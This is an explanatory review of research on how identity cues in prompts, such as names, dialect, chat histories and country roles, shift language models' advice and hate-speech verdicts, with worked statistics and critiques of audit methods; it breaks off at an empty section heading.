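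Tonneau and colleagues took names from three published lists and added them to the context as memory-style lines. They added explicit labels in the same form, using 23 wordings. Chat histories came from PRISM and the larger Community Alignment Dataset. Many participants in the second dataset opened with the same question, which let the researchers compare chats by different people that started from the same topic. For dialect, a small GPT-5 model translated the questions into African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety that many Black Americans speak. A native speaker checked all 546 translated pieces and corrected two.

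For every question, the researchers subtracted the no-cue answer from the answer with a cue, then checked whether two cues for the same group shifted answers to the same questions in the same way. The shifts correlated at 0.99 for names from different lists, 0.92 for chats from the two collections, and 0.84 for names and explicit labels. Chat histories correlated with other kinds of cue at about 0.7, and dialect at only 0.49.

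To measure bias, the researchers divided the rate of "yes" answers or the average salary for Black users by the same figure for White users. A ratio of 1 means the groups fare equally. In this invented example, a model answers 1,000 health questions under each condition, and the table shows how often it advises seeing a doctor.

| Cue | Black users | White users | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 714 | 700 | 1.02 |
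| Dialect | 684 | 720 | 0.95 |
| Explicit label | 702 | 650 | 1.08 |

An auditor who tested only dialect would report that the model sends Black users to the doctor less often than White users. One who tested only labels would report the opposite, and one who tested only names might call the model fair, even though all three had counted correctly. Averaging the three ratios gives about 1.02, which isn't useful because it doesn't describe any particular user. The 720 comes from questions in standard English without any cue, since AAVE has no White counterpart. Tonneau and colleagues made the same choice, so their dialect results compare a marked group with an unmarked one.

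The real results showed the same pattern as the invented ones. In 8 of the 9 combinations of three tasks and three models, at least two cues gave ratios for race on opposite sides of 1, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The count for gender was also 8 of 9. Assuming the direction found with most cues is correct, 32.4% of single-cue tests would get the direction of the difference wrong for race, and 22.6% would for gender.

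The 32.4% measures disagreement among cues, not error against a known truth. The majority also leans towards names, because three name lists that behave almost identically count as three cues. Dialect and chat histories disagreed with the majority most often, but they may well be closer to how a model treats real people. The reversals were also modest. The ratios for race ranged from 0.92 to 1.08, and those for GPT-5.2's salary advice from 0.999 to 1.018. Still, an 8% difference in salary would matter a great deal to the person who gets it, and an audit that gets the direction of the difference wrong would lead the developer to fix the wrong thing.

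### Why high correlations do not settle the matter

A correlation of 0.95 between two cues doesn't rule out such reversals, because most of the correlation comes from differences that have nothing to do with the group. For example, a software engineer gets a higher recommended salary than a teaching assistant under every cue.

Suppose a model recommends salaries for ten jobs, whose typical pay lies $10,000 apart, to one Black and one White user each. With names, the Black user always gets $500 more. With dialect, the Black user always gets $2,000 less. Every single gap has reversed. Yet in the ranking of all 20 figures, each has only swapped places with its neighbour, so the difference in rank, d, is 1 every time. The rank correlation is

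ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (N × (N² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 20) / (20 × 399) ≈ 0.985

where N is the number of figures. With a hundred jobs instead of ten it would exceed 0.999.

Tonneau and colleagues' correlations are lower partly because subtracting the no-cue answer removes the differences between jobs, so the two sets of numbers can't be compared directly. Even after the subtraction, most of the remaining shift is common to both groups. The shifts for Black and White users correlated at 0.98 when the cue was the same, while shifts for the same group correlated at 0.66 across different kinds of cue. When the researchers reran GPT-5.2 on a smaller sample, it advised seeking care in 72% to 92% of health questions, depending on the cue condition. The gap between groups is the difference between two large, nearly equal shifts, so it is small and its sign changes easily.

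### What else a cue brings with it

A cue can only affect a model's answers through group membership if the model associates the cue with the group. Tonneau and colleagues checked this by asking the models to classify the user in the same prompts as Black, White or unknown. The table gives the share of prompts with a Black cue that each model attributed to a Black user.

| Cue | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 2 | GPT-5.2 |
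|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| Names, across three lists | 4.7% to 11.2% | 0% | 8.6% to 35.6% |
| Chat history, across two collections | 0.1% to 1.7% | 0% | 0.2% |

GPT-5.2 did best with the list that includes Jamarcus and Tayshawn, and worst with the one that includes Marcus and Jackson. The advice shifted almost the same way with both lists, which suggests that much of the shift came from having any name in memory. Without any cue, Llama and OLMo classified nearly every user as White, while GPT-5.2 chose "unknown".

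Since a model's direct answers about a user can mislead, Tonneau and colleagues also tested whether these classifications predicted the advice. Their regression, a method that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant, compared answers to the same underlying question and had this form:

answer = level for that question + a × (model infers Black) + b × (cue is Black) + c × (reading grade)

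The reading grade uses word and sentence length to estimate how many years of school a reader needs to follow the text. In its health advice, Llama recommended care about 5 percentage points more often when it classified the user as Black rather than White (a = 0.050). The intended race of the cue added about 0.4 points (b = 0.004), and each extra reading grade lowered the rate by 1.2 points (c = −0.012). Chat histories raised the reading grade by about five, so they would lower the rate by about 6 points regardless of who wrote them.

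Reading grade was a significant predictor in all nine pairs of task and model, and inferred race was significant in seven. Wherever inferred race was significant, it had a larger effect than cued race. In GPT-5.2's salary advice, for example, the effect was $1,239 for inferred race and $238 for cued race. For Llama, however, the three factors together explained under 5% of the variation left after accounting for the question. Reading grade may also be a proxy for length, tone or subject, which also differ between texts with and without a chat history in front.

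A model can treat a group worse without identifying its members. OLMo never classified an AAVE speaker as Black, yet it recommended salaries about 8% lower in response to AAVE than to standard English. Something similar may hold for gender. *It's How You Ask* (2026) paired each of two writing styles, one associated with women and one with men, with both male and female names at the end of the message. The style affected the answers more than the name did.

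Reading grade also doesn't measure what a conversation is about. Neplenbroek and colleagues' 2026 study of real chats found far larger gaps between conversations than between groups. They measured each chat's topic, 27 emotions, politeness, readability and other features, and tested which predicted the advice. Topic was generally the strongest predictor. In the regression for Llama's salary advice after Community Alignment chats, which accounted for 78% of the variation, the largest weight for a topic was $4,221, compared with $107 for an emotion and $85 for a demographic attribute. The weights aren't perfectly comparable, because a chat either has a topic or doesn't, while emotions come in degrees, but this is unlikely to explain a fortyfold gap.

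Chats about pets made the models more likely to recommend a doctor, and chats about the plot of *The Handmaid's Tale* or *1984* led to more liberal answers on politics. About three quarters of the Community Alignment chats began with an opening question that the organisers supplied, so these effects probably don't just reflect the kind of people who choose to talk about those topics.

However, conversation topic does not account for most of the group differences. When Neplenbroek and colleagues added topic to their regressions, the weight of the demographic attributes fell by only about 14% on average. Their chats came from paid participants, and the advice questions did not follow naturally from them. Someone who has just discussed job hunting may well ask about salaries, but few people go from discussing haircuts to asking about tenancy law.

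### System prompt or user message

A cue's position in the prompt matters especially for memory, because a product inserts its notes where the user can't see them, much as an operator writes a system prompt. The evidence on position conflicts. Weeber and colleagues found stronger effects when the cue was in the user message. For example, the age gap in salaries was $7,849 there and $5,286 in the system prompt. They attribute the difference to the user message coming later, closer to the question. Neumann and colleagues had found stronger effects in the system prompt.

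Neumann and colleagues had six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google describe 50 groups, from socialists to people with diabetes. Each model wrote a 200-word description of every group for an audience from each of the groups. A classifier scored how negative each description was, and the researchers measured bias as the gap between the audiences that received the most and the least negative descriptions. In five of the six models, the gap was wider when the system prompt named the audience than when the user's message did. For GPT-4o mini, the position made almost no difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accused centrists of serving to "maintain the status quo" when the system prompt said that the user was a socialist, but called them pragmatic and middle-class when the user's message said so.

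In a second experiment, the models ranked four cases, such as patients waiting for an organ, by priority in each of 40 scenarios. In five of six models, explicit cues again moved the ranking further from the no-cue baseline when they were in the system prompt than when they were in the user message. But implicit cues, such as tastes and habits, affected the larger models more when they were in the user message.

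The wording also differed between the two positions, though. The user message contained only "I am" and the group, while the system prompt identified the user and included an instruction to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". That instruction alone could explain why Claude gave a socialist's view of centrists, and the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of position. Weeber and colleagues kept the wording much closer, with "The user is" in one position and "I am" in the other. One of their five templates, "You are talking to a" followed by the group, was identical in both positions, so comparing only the results for that template would isolate the effect of position almost completely.

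Weeber and colleagues have the better evidence on the effect of position alone, although they used different models and asked mostly yes-or-no questions, while Neumann and colleagues collected free text. The older result from Neumann and colleagues may be more useful as a warning about instructions. If a product tells its model to tailor every answer to what it remembers, that instruction could matter more than where the memory appears in the prompt.

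### From simulated users to real ones

Synthetic chat histories depend on how a model imitates the writing of people from a group, as do experiments in which one model plays the user and another answers. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 451 people and 31 user simulators did the same kinds of task with a chatbot. The simulators were too cooperative, wrote too much alike and rarely showed frustration, so the chatbot succeeded more often with them than with people.

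This problem is more serious because it affects some groups more than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on online shopping tasks. The simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of AAVE and Indian English. Researchers who use them to look for unequal treatment will therefore get the least reliable data on some of the groups most likely to be treated unequally.

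Simulation also weakens the counterfactual test. Changing one fact about a simulated user should leave everything else the same, but a model told to play a richer user may also play an older and better-educated one. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) reports such shifts in surveys and longer conversations, and proposes checking for them with a negative control outcome, a question whose answer the change should not affect. If the simulated user's answer changes anyway, the experiment is in effect comparing two different people. Specifying more of the user's attributes at the start reduced the problem considerably.

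Written profiles and memory lines avoid this problem, because no model plays the user, but they miss what people care about. For *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), researchers built a personalised research assistant that did well on automatic measures, then showed it to real users. The users were dissatisfied with 27% of what they judged, for nine common reasons that the automatic measures had all missed. According to Weeber and colleagues, *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) did find written profiles a promising substitute for real users' accounts, but on only thirteen questions.

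### What a sound test includes

To test whether what a chatbot remembers about Amina would change its verdicts on posts from the parents' group, a researcher needs labelled posts, a baseline with no cue, and a condition with an irrelevant note, such as "User owns a bicycle". If that note changes as many verdicts as the name Amina does, the changes can't be attributed to her name.

The next step is to test several cues for the same group. Weeber and colleagues and Tonneau and colleagues both recommend this, and they favour cues that real users produce. For Amina, these would be a name line, a city line, a summary like the one ChatGPT writes and some real chats, with an explicit label as an extreme case. The test needs dozens of names or chats per group, and the analysis has to treat each chat as one piece of evidence, however many answers follow it. Chats from different groups should share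 a topic, or the test will measure the effect of the topic instead.

Tonneau and colleagues also recommend auditing the cues before drawing conclusions about groups. The audit would record how often the model infers the intended group from each cue, and how the cues differ in length, reading grade and tone. To compare positions, researchers should use the same sentence in both, without adding an instruction to adapt the answer.

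The report should then state, separately for each cue, how many verdicts changed and in which direction. With ten million responses, almost any difference can become statistically significant, including one too small for Amina to notice. Before anyone applies the result to a product, researchers should test the same posts on a smaller sample of real accounts. If the gap between those accounts differs from the gap between the simulated ones, the simulation needs correcting.

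## Country and language cues in hate speech detection

Piot and colleagues came closest to such a test for location and hate speech. Their experiment has labelled posts and a no-cue baseline, but only one cue per country and no irrelevant note to measure how much any added sentence would change the verdicts.

### The posts, the countries and the prompt

The posts come from MetaHate, a collection of more than 1.2 million English social media posts that the same team compiled from 36 older datasets. Only 24,132 posts name the author's country, most often the United States, India, Australia or the United Kingdom. The researchers set aside 19,306 of these for later training and tested the models on the other 4,826. Their results imply that about 1,316 of the test posts, or 27%, are labeled hateful.

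They then added twelve countries to test whether the models had absorbed Western prejudices about them. They drew these at random from three groups in rankings by Our World in Data, a research organisation: the bottom 25 countries for human rights, the bottom 25 for the legal equality of LGBTQ+ people, and those where the law requires married women to obey their husbands. The twelve were Nigeria and Uganda in Africa, Cuba and Nicaragua in Latin America, Belarus and Russia in Europe, and Afghanistan, Brunei, China, North Korea, Qatar and Saudi Arabia in Asia. They didn't run the full set of posts with any country that has a good record on rights, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a bad reputation from the effect of naming any country.

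The five models were Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Mistral's Nemo (12 billion), Google's Gemma 3 (27 billion), Microsoft's Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion), and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek (8 billion). All ran in a compressed form that needs less memory but can reduce accuracy somewhat. Piot and colleagues left out commercial chatbots because outsiders can't tell whether an answer comes from the model or from a filter around it. The five models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are much weaker than the ones behind today's chatbots.

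In each prompt, the researchers told the model to adopt the identity of someone from a particular country and to answer "in strict accordance with the nature of this identity". They then asked whether a message was hateful and allowed only True or False. Because they did not define hate speech, a model told to answer as an Afghan could apply whatever standard it attributed to Afghans, but the researchers marked its answer against a label that someone else had assigned under a different standard.

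Every model judged the posts under four conditions:

- baseline: the English post, with no country
- country: the English post, with the role
- language: the post in the official language of the country, with no role
- both: the translated post, with the role

### Misses and false alarms

A classifier can miss a hateful post or flag a harmless one. The false negative rate is the share of hateful posts that the model calls harmless, so it measures only the first kind of mistake. F1-macro takes both into account. In this invented example, a model judges 100 posts, of which 30 are hateful, with and without a country role.

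| | No country | With a country |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts caught | 18 | 21 |
| Hateful posts missed | 12 | 9 |
| Harmless posts passed | 62 | 35 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 8 | 35 |

The false negative rate falls from 12/30 = 40% to 9/30 = 30%, which looks like an improvement. F1 is a score for one class of posts:

F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + all mistakes)

Here "correct" counts the posts of that class that the model got right, and "all mistakes" counts both misses and false alarms. Without a country, the model makes 20 mistakes. Its F1 is 36/56 = 0.64 for hateful posts and 124/144 = 0.86 for harmless ones, and F1-macro is the average of the two, 0.75. With a country, it makes 44 mistakes. Its F1 falls to 42/86 = 0.49 for hateful posts and 70/114 = 0.61 for harmless ones, and F1-macro falls to 0.55. The model misses fewer hateful posts when given a country because it flags far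 more posts, including half of the harmless ones.

### Five models, two directions

The invented figures are close to what happened to DeepSeek's model. Piot and colleagues report misses and F1-macro for all five models but no false alarm rates. The table includes estimates of those rates, based on the two published scores and the 27% share of hateful posts.

| Model | Hateful posts missed: baseline → country | Harmless posts flagged (estimate): baseline → country | F1-macro: baseline → country |
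|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 32.37% → 71.42% | 17% → 6% | 0.743 → 0.627 |
| Nemo | 16.95% → 30.66% | 16% → 17% | 0.806 → 0.751 |
| Gemma 3 | 54.11% → 75.13% | 24% → 13% | 0.608 → 0.561 |
| DeepSeek | 42.36% → 31.79% | 11% → 47% | 0.741 → 0.554 |
| Phi 4 | 7.67% → 6.06% | 42% → 53% | 0.664 → 0.596 |

Giving the models a country role lowered F1-macro for all five, meaning they reproduced the labels less well. Labelling each of these posts by coin toss would score about 0.47. Llama and Gemma flagged fewer posts as hateful when given a role, with Llama's share falling from roughly 31% of all posts to about 12%. DeepSeek's model and Phi 4 flagged more. DeepSeek's share rose from about a quarter to about half, and Phi 4's rose from a baseline that was already above half.

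Unlike the other models, Nemo raised false alarms about as often as before but missed nearly twice as many hateful posts. Llama's result could come from a shift in its threshold for labeling a post hateful, with little change in how well it distinguishes hateful posts from others. A threshold shift alone doesn't explain Nemo's result, because a stricter threshold would also have reduced false alarms.

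The same sentence made one model lenient and the other harsh, even though the two share most of what they learned about Saudi Arabia or Russia. DeepSeek made its model by training a Llama 3.1 model further on answers from its larger model R1. The opposite results are hard to explain if models have simply learned that people in these countries tolerate hate speech and answer accordingly. How a company trains a model to follow instructions seems to matter at least as much as the stereotypes in the original training text. The experiment's limit of 256 tokens per answer may also have contributed, because DeepSeek's model normally reasons at length before it answers and the limit may have cut some of that reasoning short.

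### Llama country by country

Piot and colleagues break down Llama's results by country, since its miss rate rose most of all the models. Dividing the number of misses by the miss rate gives the number of hateful posts each percentage is based on. The last column shows what the miss rate would be if Llama had correctly flagged every hateful post missing from that count.

| Role | Missed | Reported rate | Hateful posts behind the rate | Lowest possible rate |
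|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 426 | 32.37% | 1,316 | |
| United Kingdom | 27 | 54.00% | 50 | |
| United States | 554 | 59.76% | 927 | |
| Uganda | 815 | 62.02% | 1,314 | 61.9% |
| Nigeria | 817 | 62.08% | 1,316 | 62.1% |
| China | 815 | 64.33% | 1,267 | 61.9% |
| Afghanistan | 858 | 66.67% | 1,287 | 65.2% |
| Australia | 78 | 69.64% | 112 | |
| Belarus | 821 | 70.23% | 1,169 | 62.4% |
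| Qatar | 897 | 72.46% | 1,238 | 68.2% |
| Nicaragua | 936 | 76.47% | 1,224 | 71.1% |
| Saudi Arabia | 845 | 77.52% | 1,090 | 64.2% |
| Brunei | 965 | 78.58% | 1,228 | 73.3% |
| Russia | 958 | 78.91% | 1,214 | 72.8% |
| Cuba | 891 | 79.77% | 1,117 | 67.7% |
| North Korea | 517 | 91.67% | 564 | 39.3% |

For the United Kingdom, the United States and Australia, the researchers apparently used the role only on posts whose author came from that country, so Llama played a Briton only for British posts. The United Kingdom's 54% is based on about 50 hateful posts, and most of the posts behind Russia's 79% are different ones. If British users write cruder insults, which are easier to recognise, the United Kingdom's rate would be lower whatever role the model played. The paper's comparison between Western and other countries is therefore not a counterfactual test, because both the role and the posts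 changed.

For the other twelve countries, the number of posts varies because the researchers discarded invalid answers, such as statements that the model could not perform the task. With a Nigerian role, Llama gave a usable verdict on all 1,316 hateful posts, but with a North Korean role it apparently did so on only 564, fewer than half. This makes the North Korean rate of 91.67%, the most striking figure in the paper, also the least reliable. If Llama declined to answer mainly on the most blatant posts, the remaining ones would be the hard cases, and the rate would exaggerate its tendency to excuse hatred. The paper also reports inconsistent rates. Elsewhere it groups North Korea with Nigeria and Uganda at around 62%, and it gives Cuba, Nicaragua and Russia rates of 86% to 93% in one passage and 76% to 80% in another.

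Even so, the missing answers can't explain the overall rise. If Llama had caught every post that dropped out, its miss rate would still be at least 61.9% for eleven of the twelve countries and 39.3% for North Korea, compared with 32.37% at baseline. Nigeria is the cleanest comparison because no posts are missing. On the same 1,316 hateful posts, Llama missed 426 without a role and 817 with one.

Some differences between countries also remain regardless of how the missing posts are counted. Llama missed at least 73.3% of the hateful posts in the role of someone from Brunei and at most 62.1% in the role of a Nigerian, a gap of at least 11 percentage points on the same posts with only the country's name changed. Saudi Arabia's position is less certain because its rate could be anywhere from 64% to 81%, depending on the missing posts, and that range overlaps with most of the others.

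### The American role

In the paper's table, Llama's miss rate for hate speech is 85% higher than the baseline for the United States and 67% higher for the United Kingdom. The paper's text instead puts both rates at around 80% of the baseline, which would mean that a British or American role made Llama better at catching hate speech. This is most likely a mistake for "80% higher", which would also fit the paper's next sentence, where the rates for Nigeria and Uganda are about 10% higher still.

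The baseline rate covers posts from all countries, so it isn't the right comparison for posts by Americans. But without a role, Llama missed 426 hateful posts in the entire test set, so it missed at most 426 of the 927 by Americans. In the American role, it missed 554 of those 927. The role therefore made Llama miss at least 128 more hateful posts, a rise of at least 13.8 percentage points. The same reasoning can't show a rise for the United Kingdom or Australia, because Llama could have missed every hateful post from those countries at baseline.

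If even an American role raises the miss rate, a good part of the effect probably comes from telling the model to play any role at all, and only the rest from the country's reputation. This also affects how to interpret the post about songs sung by girls, which Llama called hateful as an American and not hateful as a Saudi. An American role tends to turn "hateful" into "not hateful", so Llama's answer as an American was more likely its default than a correction, and the Saudi role probably caused the mistake.

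The published significance tests don't help resolve this. For the United Kingdom, the paper reports a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance, of about 6 × 10⁻⁸². A standard test comparing 27 misses in 50 posts with 426 in 1,316 gives roughly 0.001. The United States has eighteen times as many hateful posts and a larger gap, yet its published p-value is 0.00015, which is much weaker evidence of a difference. The researchers may have tested all verdicts, not only the misses, but it is hard to see how that would make the United Kingdom's result the stronger one.

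Nemo's results by country are less detailed. Piot and colleagues say that the twelve added countries did not have higher miss rates, and that only Australia stood out, at 46.67%. Yet Nemo's overall miss rate rose from 16.95% to 30.66%, and there were too few Australian posts to explain that rise. Presumably the rates for the twelve were close to one another and all well above the baseline. The researchers connect the Australian figure with prejudice against refugees and immigrants in Australia, which the model might have learned and reproduced. A simpler possibility is that the Australian posts are harder to judge, which would explain why Nemo and Llama both did badly on them.

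### Translated posts

Translation alone changed miss rates much less than a role did. Llama missed 32.22% of the hateful posts in translation, compared with 32.37% in English, and no model's miss rate changed by more than about two percentage points.

| Model | Missed, translated | Missed, translated with role | F1-macro, translated | F1-macro, translated with role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 32.22% | 71.20% | 0.739 | 0.599 |
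| Nemo | 17.48% | 26.61% | 0.791 | 0.718 |
| Gemma 3 | 56.26% | 81.43% | 0.620 | 0.495 |
| DeepSeek | 41.13% | 40.70% | 0.693 | 0.535 |
| Phi 4 | 7.60% | 8.41% | 0.621 | 0.528 |

F1-macro still fell by 0.04 to 0.05 for DeepSeek and Phi 4. They didn't miss more hateful posts, so they must have flagged more harmless ones. Gemma's score rose slightly. All five models did worse with the role and the translation together than with the role alone, and Gemma scored barely above chance. Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek also gave more than 7,000 invalid answers in this condition, so the scores cover only the posts that received valid answers.

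Translation can change many individual verdicts without changing the miss rate. For example, if it turns 100 correct verdicts on hateful posts into misses and 100 misses into correct verdicts, the rate stays the same. *Unseen Harm* (Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift, 2026) counted the changed verdicts directly. It used about 4,500 posts by Urdu speakers, some in Urdu script, some in Latin letters and some mixed with English. Five models each sorted the posts into hateful, offensive or normal, then translated them into English and sorted them again.

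The label changed for 15.9% of posts with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 27.3% with Llama 3.1 and 31.6% with a small Qwen model. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were close to Gemini, at 18% or less. Some of these changes are only between "hateful" and "offensive". The more worrying kind, in which a model labelled the original post normal but flagged its English translation, occurred for 2.4% of posts with GPT-4o and 9.9% with Qwen. These rates aren't comparable with Piot and colleagues' false negative rates, because they are shares of all posts and treat the model's label for the English version as correct.

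The number of labels that change depends partly on the translator. On a sample of 125 posts, Kara-Isitt and colleagues replaced the models' own translations with those of two other systems. With Google Translate, the three commercial models changed 12% to 15% of their labels, about as many as with their own translations. With NLLB, an open translation model that is probably weaker on Urdu, they changed 19% to 25%. Some of a model's apparently uneven treatment of languages therefore comes from meaning lost or altered in translation. Translating English posts into Malay or Persian could cause the same problem, and even an accurate translation of an Australian's post is poor evidence of what people in Brunei write.

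The language condition also mixes the language of the post with the language of the user, which can differ in a product. Someone in Riyadh may ask in Arabic about an English post, or in English about an Arabic one. The experiment changed the language of the post, so it provides little evidence about the first case, where the post stays in English and only the user's language hints at who is asking.

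### Doubtful labels

Piot and colleagues examined 100 of the false negatives that remained after they had trained Llama and Nemo further to reduce the bias. They doubted the dataset's label in 74 of them, so the models may have been right about those posts. One reads "I hate racist people very much", which the dataset counts as hate speech although the usual definitions don't protect racists as a group. Another 14 posts, most of them aimed at women, were hateful without using swear words. The rest included sarcasm, rhetorical questions and comparisons.

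The labels also conflict with one another. The post about songs sung by girls is labeled hateful, but a post that reads "call me sexist but I hate audiobooks read by women" is labeled harmless, so flagging it counted as a false alarm. A person applying one definition would probably give both posts the same label. Some contradictions were inevitable because MetaHate combines 36 datasets whose makers used different definitions and annotators.

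The finding that 74% of misses were correct verdicts can't be applied to Llama's original misses, because the sample came from the retrained models. Those models catch many more of the clear cases, so doubtful ones make up a larger share of what they still miss. Bad labels also can't create a difference between two conditions. "I hate racist people very much" has the same label whether Llama plays a Nigerian or has no role, so any change in the verdict comes from the role.

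The bad labels do affect whether a change counts as worse. When a role leads Llama to stop calling that post hateful, the change is scored as a new miss, although most people would call it an improvement. Mislabelling could account for the whole rise with the Nigerian role only if almost all of the 391 additional misses were mislabelled posts, which would be about 30% of all the posts labelled hateful. That seems high, but nobody has checked. Having several people relabel those 391 posts, without knowing what the model said, would settle the question and take little work.

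### Other roles, same model

If playing a role were enough to impair a model's judgement, other roles should impair it similarly. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) tested political roles in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*. They had each model play characters from 200,000 invented descriptions and fill in the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire on economic and social attitudes, as each one. For the main comparison, they picked 400 characters per model from the four extreme corners of the results and had the models judge the same 10,000 posts in each of these roles.

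Political roles hardly affected Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the model that did so badly with country cues. Its F1-macro was 0.721 without a role and averaged 0.723 with one. It missed 28% of hateful posts in left-libertarian roles and 31% in right-authoritarian ones. The 70-billion-parameter Llama had a wider gap, missing 16.5% and 26.2% respectively, so a larger model isn't necessarily more neutral.

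This makes it unlikely that giving Llama a role, whatever the role, is enough to push its miss rate past 60%. The rise in the country experiment must have a more specific cause, either the countries themselves, the demand for "strict accordance", or the posts. The miss rate rose even with an American role, which suggests that the wording is responsible. *Multi3Hate* (Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher, 2024) compared five models' verdicts on memes with those of annotators from several cultures and found that models already lean towards American judgements of hate speech. An American identity should therefore have changed little if only the country mattered.

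Political roles did sharply worsen one model's performance when Civelli and colleagues tested memes. The F1-macro of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that can read images dropped from 0.594 to 0.423, and with roles it missed more than 90% of the hateful memes. The paper describes the overall effect of roles on accuracy as negligible, which was true for most of the models, but this one's performance fell in much the same way as Llama's did with countries. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, likewise found substantial changes in four open models that played different personality types. Small models seem prone to large and rather unpredictable changes when given a role, and the role that triggers them varies from model to model.

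The effect of the wording would be easy to test. Piot and colleagues took their sentence from a set of three role templates and left the other two for future work. One of those two only asks the model to mirror the person's knowledge and abilities. *From Anger to Joy* (2025), which examines how nationality roles change the emotions that models attribute to people, uses all three templates. Running the hate speech test with each template would show how much of Llama's rise depends on a single phrase.

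### Playing a Saudi and answering one

So far the evidence on country cues comes from role assignments, whereas a chatbot's memory would describe the user. A model assigned a role has to predict how somebody else would judge the post, and people in different countries judge differently. In the meme study, annotators from the United States and India gave the same label to only 67% of the memes. Piot and colleagues have no labels from people in the twelve countries, so we can't tell from their data whether Llama stereotyped Saudis or correctly predicted what many of them would say.

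No published study appears to have tested hate speech detection with the user described as living in a particular country, or to have directly repeated the experiment on newer models. The closest evidence on user descriptions comes from Col and Chan's *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers free-text answers. They gave five models 100 requests unrelated to place, and repeated them for each of 193 countries. They named the country in a short user profile before the request, in a system prompt that introduced the model as an assistant "for a user in" that country, or in both. They counted how often the answers mentioned the country.

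Answers almost never mentioned the user's country when no location was given. With both cues, Llama 3.1 mentioned it in 31.7% of its answers. For example, when asked for a sentence with certain vowel sounds for a user in Kyrgyzstan, it wrote about the residents of Bishkek. Among newer commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the country in 16.0% of answers when it was in the profile and 3.8% when it was in the system prompt. For GPT-5-nano, the figures were 9.3% and 12.2%. So a plain description of the user can change answers on unrelated subjects, in models from 2025 and 2026 as well as in older ones.

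A story has to be set somewhere, and the user's country is as good a choice as any, but a True or False answer can't include a place, so the description wouldn't necessarily change a verdict. The study's control is more useful. When Col and Chan set the location to "Unknown", Llama's rate still rose from 0.04% to between 0.5% and 2.9%, depending on the position of the line. That may be partly because models treated the word as a place name and wrote of "the kingdom of Unknown", but it suggests that a profile can matter even when it contains no information. The hate speech experiment has no equivalent control, such as a role as "someone" with no country given, so we can't tell how much of the rise from 32% to 71% came from the countries.

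The missing test would need few changes, since Piot and colleagues have published their code. It would replace the role with a memory-style line such as "User is from Saudi Arabia", the kind Tonneau and colleagues used for race and gender. Every model would judge all 4,826 posts for every country, including the United Kingdom and the United States, and once more with the country set to "Unknown". The test would count refusals as a separate outcome instead of dropping them. If Llama's miss rate stayed near 32%, the role prompt would account for most of the published effect. If it rose, a line that many users already have in their chatbot's memory would be enough to make Llama miss more hateful posts.

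## Identity cues about the annotator or the speaker

A line such as "User is from Saudi Arabia" describes the person who asks for a verdict. Moderation researchers also give models cues about the annotator, whose judgement the model is meant to imitate, and the speaker, who wrote the post. An invented post might read, "The Paki boys next door were up singing till four after the cricket." Tonneau, Liu and colleagues note in *From Languages to Geographies* (2024) that "Paki" is a racial slur in Britain but a neutral short form of "Pakistani" in Pakistan.

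| Person described | Cue | Question the model has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| User | "The user lives in Lahore." | Is this post hate speech? |
| Annotator | "You are a British Pakistani annotator." | How would a British Pakistani label this post? |
| Speaker | "A man in Lahore wrote this post." | Is this post hate speech, given who wrote it and where? |

A cue about the user doesn't change the question, so it shouldn't change the verdict. But a different verdict may be correct when the cue describes the annotator or the speaker. With an annotator cue, the model has to predict how people in a group would answer. The right prediction may differ between groups, and researchers can check it by asking people in the group. A speaker cue is evidence about what the sentence means. The same sentence is probably a complaint about noise if a man in Lahore writes it, and a slur about his neighbours if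 a man in Leeds does.

Memory normally supplies cues only about the user, but a model can be wrong about who a line describes, as some models were in Neumann and colleagues' tests. If someone pastes in a post without saying where it came from, a model might also assume the user wrote it.

### Where the post was made

In one experiment, naming a country improved verdicts on whether posts were hateful. Masud, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Hate Personified*, used 1,580 English posts that annotators in the United States, Australia, the United Kingdom, South Africa and Singapore had all labelled. They put "The following statement was made in" and a country's name before each post, then asked whether the statement was hateful. They ran all the posts through Flan-T5-XXL, an open model from Google with 11 billion parameters, and a sample of 500 through OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

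They measured agreement between model and annotators with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that guessing would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a model and an annotator agree on 80% of posts and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Without a cue, κ between the model's labels and the majority label was 0.297 for Flan-T5 and 0.517 for GPT-3.5.

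Naming the country made Flan-T5 agree more with the annotators of all five countries, with the largest effect for South Africa and the smallest for the United Kingdom. GPT-3.5 agreed more with annotators in the three Western countries than with those in South Africa and Singapore. Masud and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 posts in four other languages. Naming the language raised κ from 0.242 to 0.371 for Hindi, and by between 0.035 and 0.081 for German, French and Arabic.

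The language result is odd, because GPT-3.5 could already identify a post as Hindi from its text. Perhaps any introductory sentence would have helped a little. The country result has a similar weakness. The prompts named each of the five countries in turn for the same post, so at least four of the five were false. For each country's annotators, Masud and colleagues compared only the answers given with that country's name and the answers given with no cue. The existing data would be enough to check whether naming Singapore brought Flan-T5 just as close to American annotators. If it did, the cue made the model better in general rather than more Singaporean.

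Even so, Masud and colleagues' result contrasts with the loss of accuracy that Piot and colleagues found when models played someone from a country. Masud and colleagues' sentence describes the post without asking the model to play anyone, and they scored the answers against those of people who live in the country. Either difference could contribute to the contrast, as could the choice of models.

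### Who judged it, and what they decided

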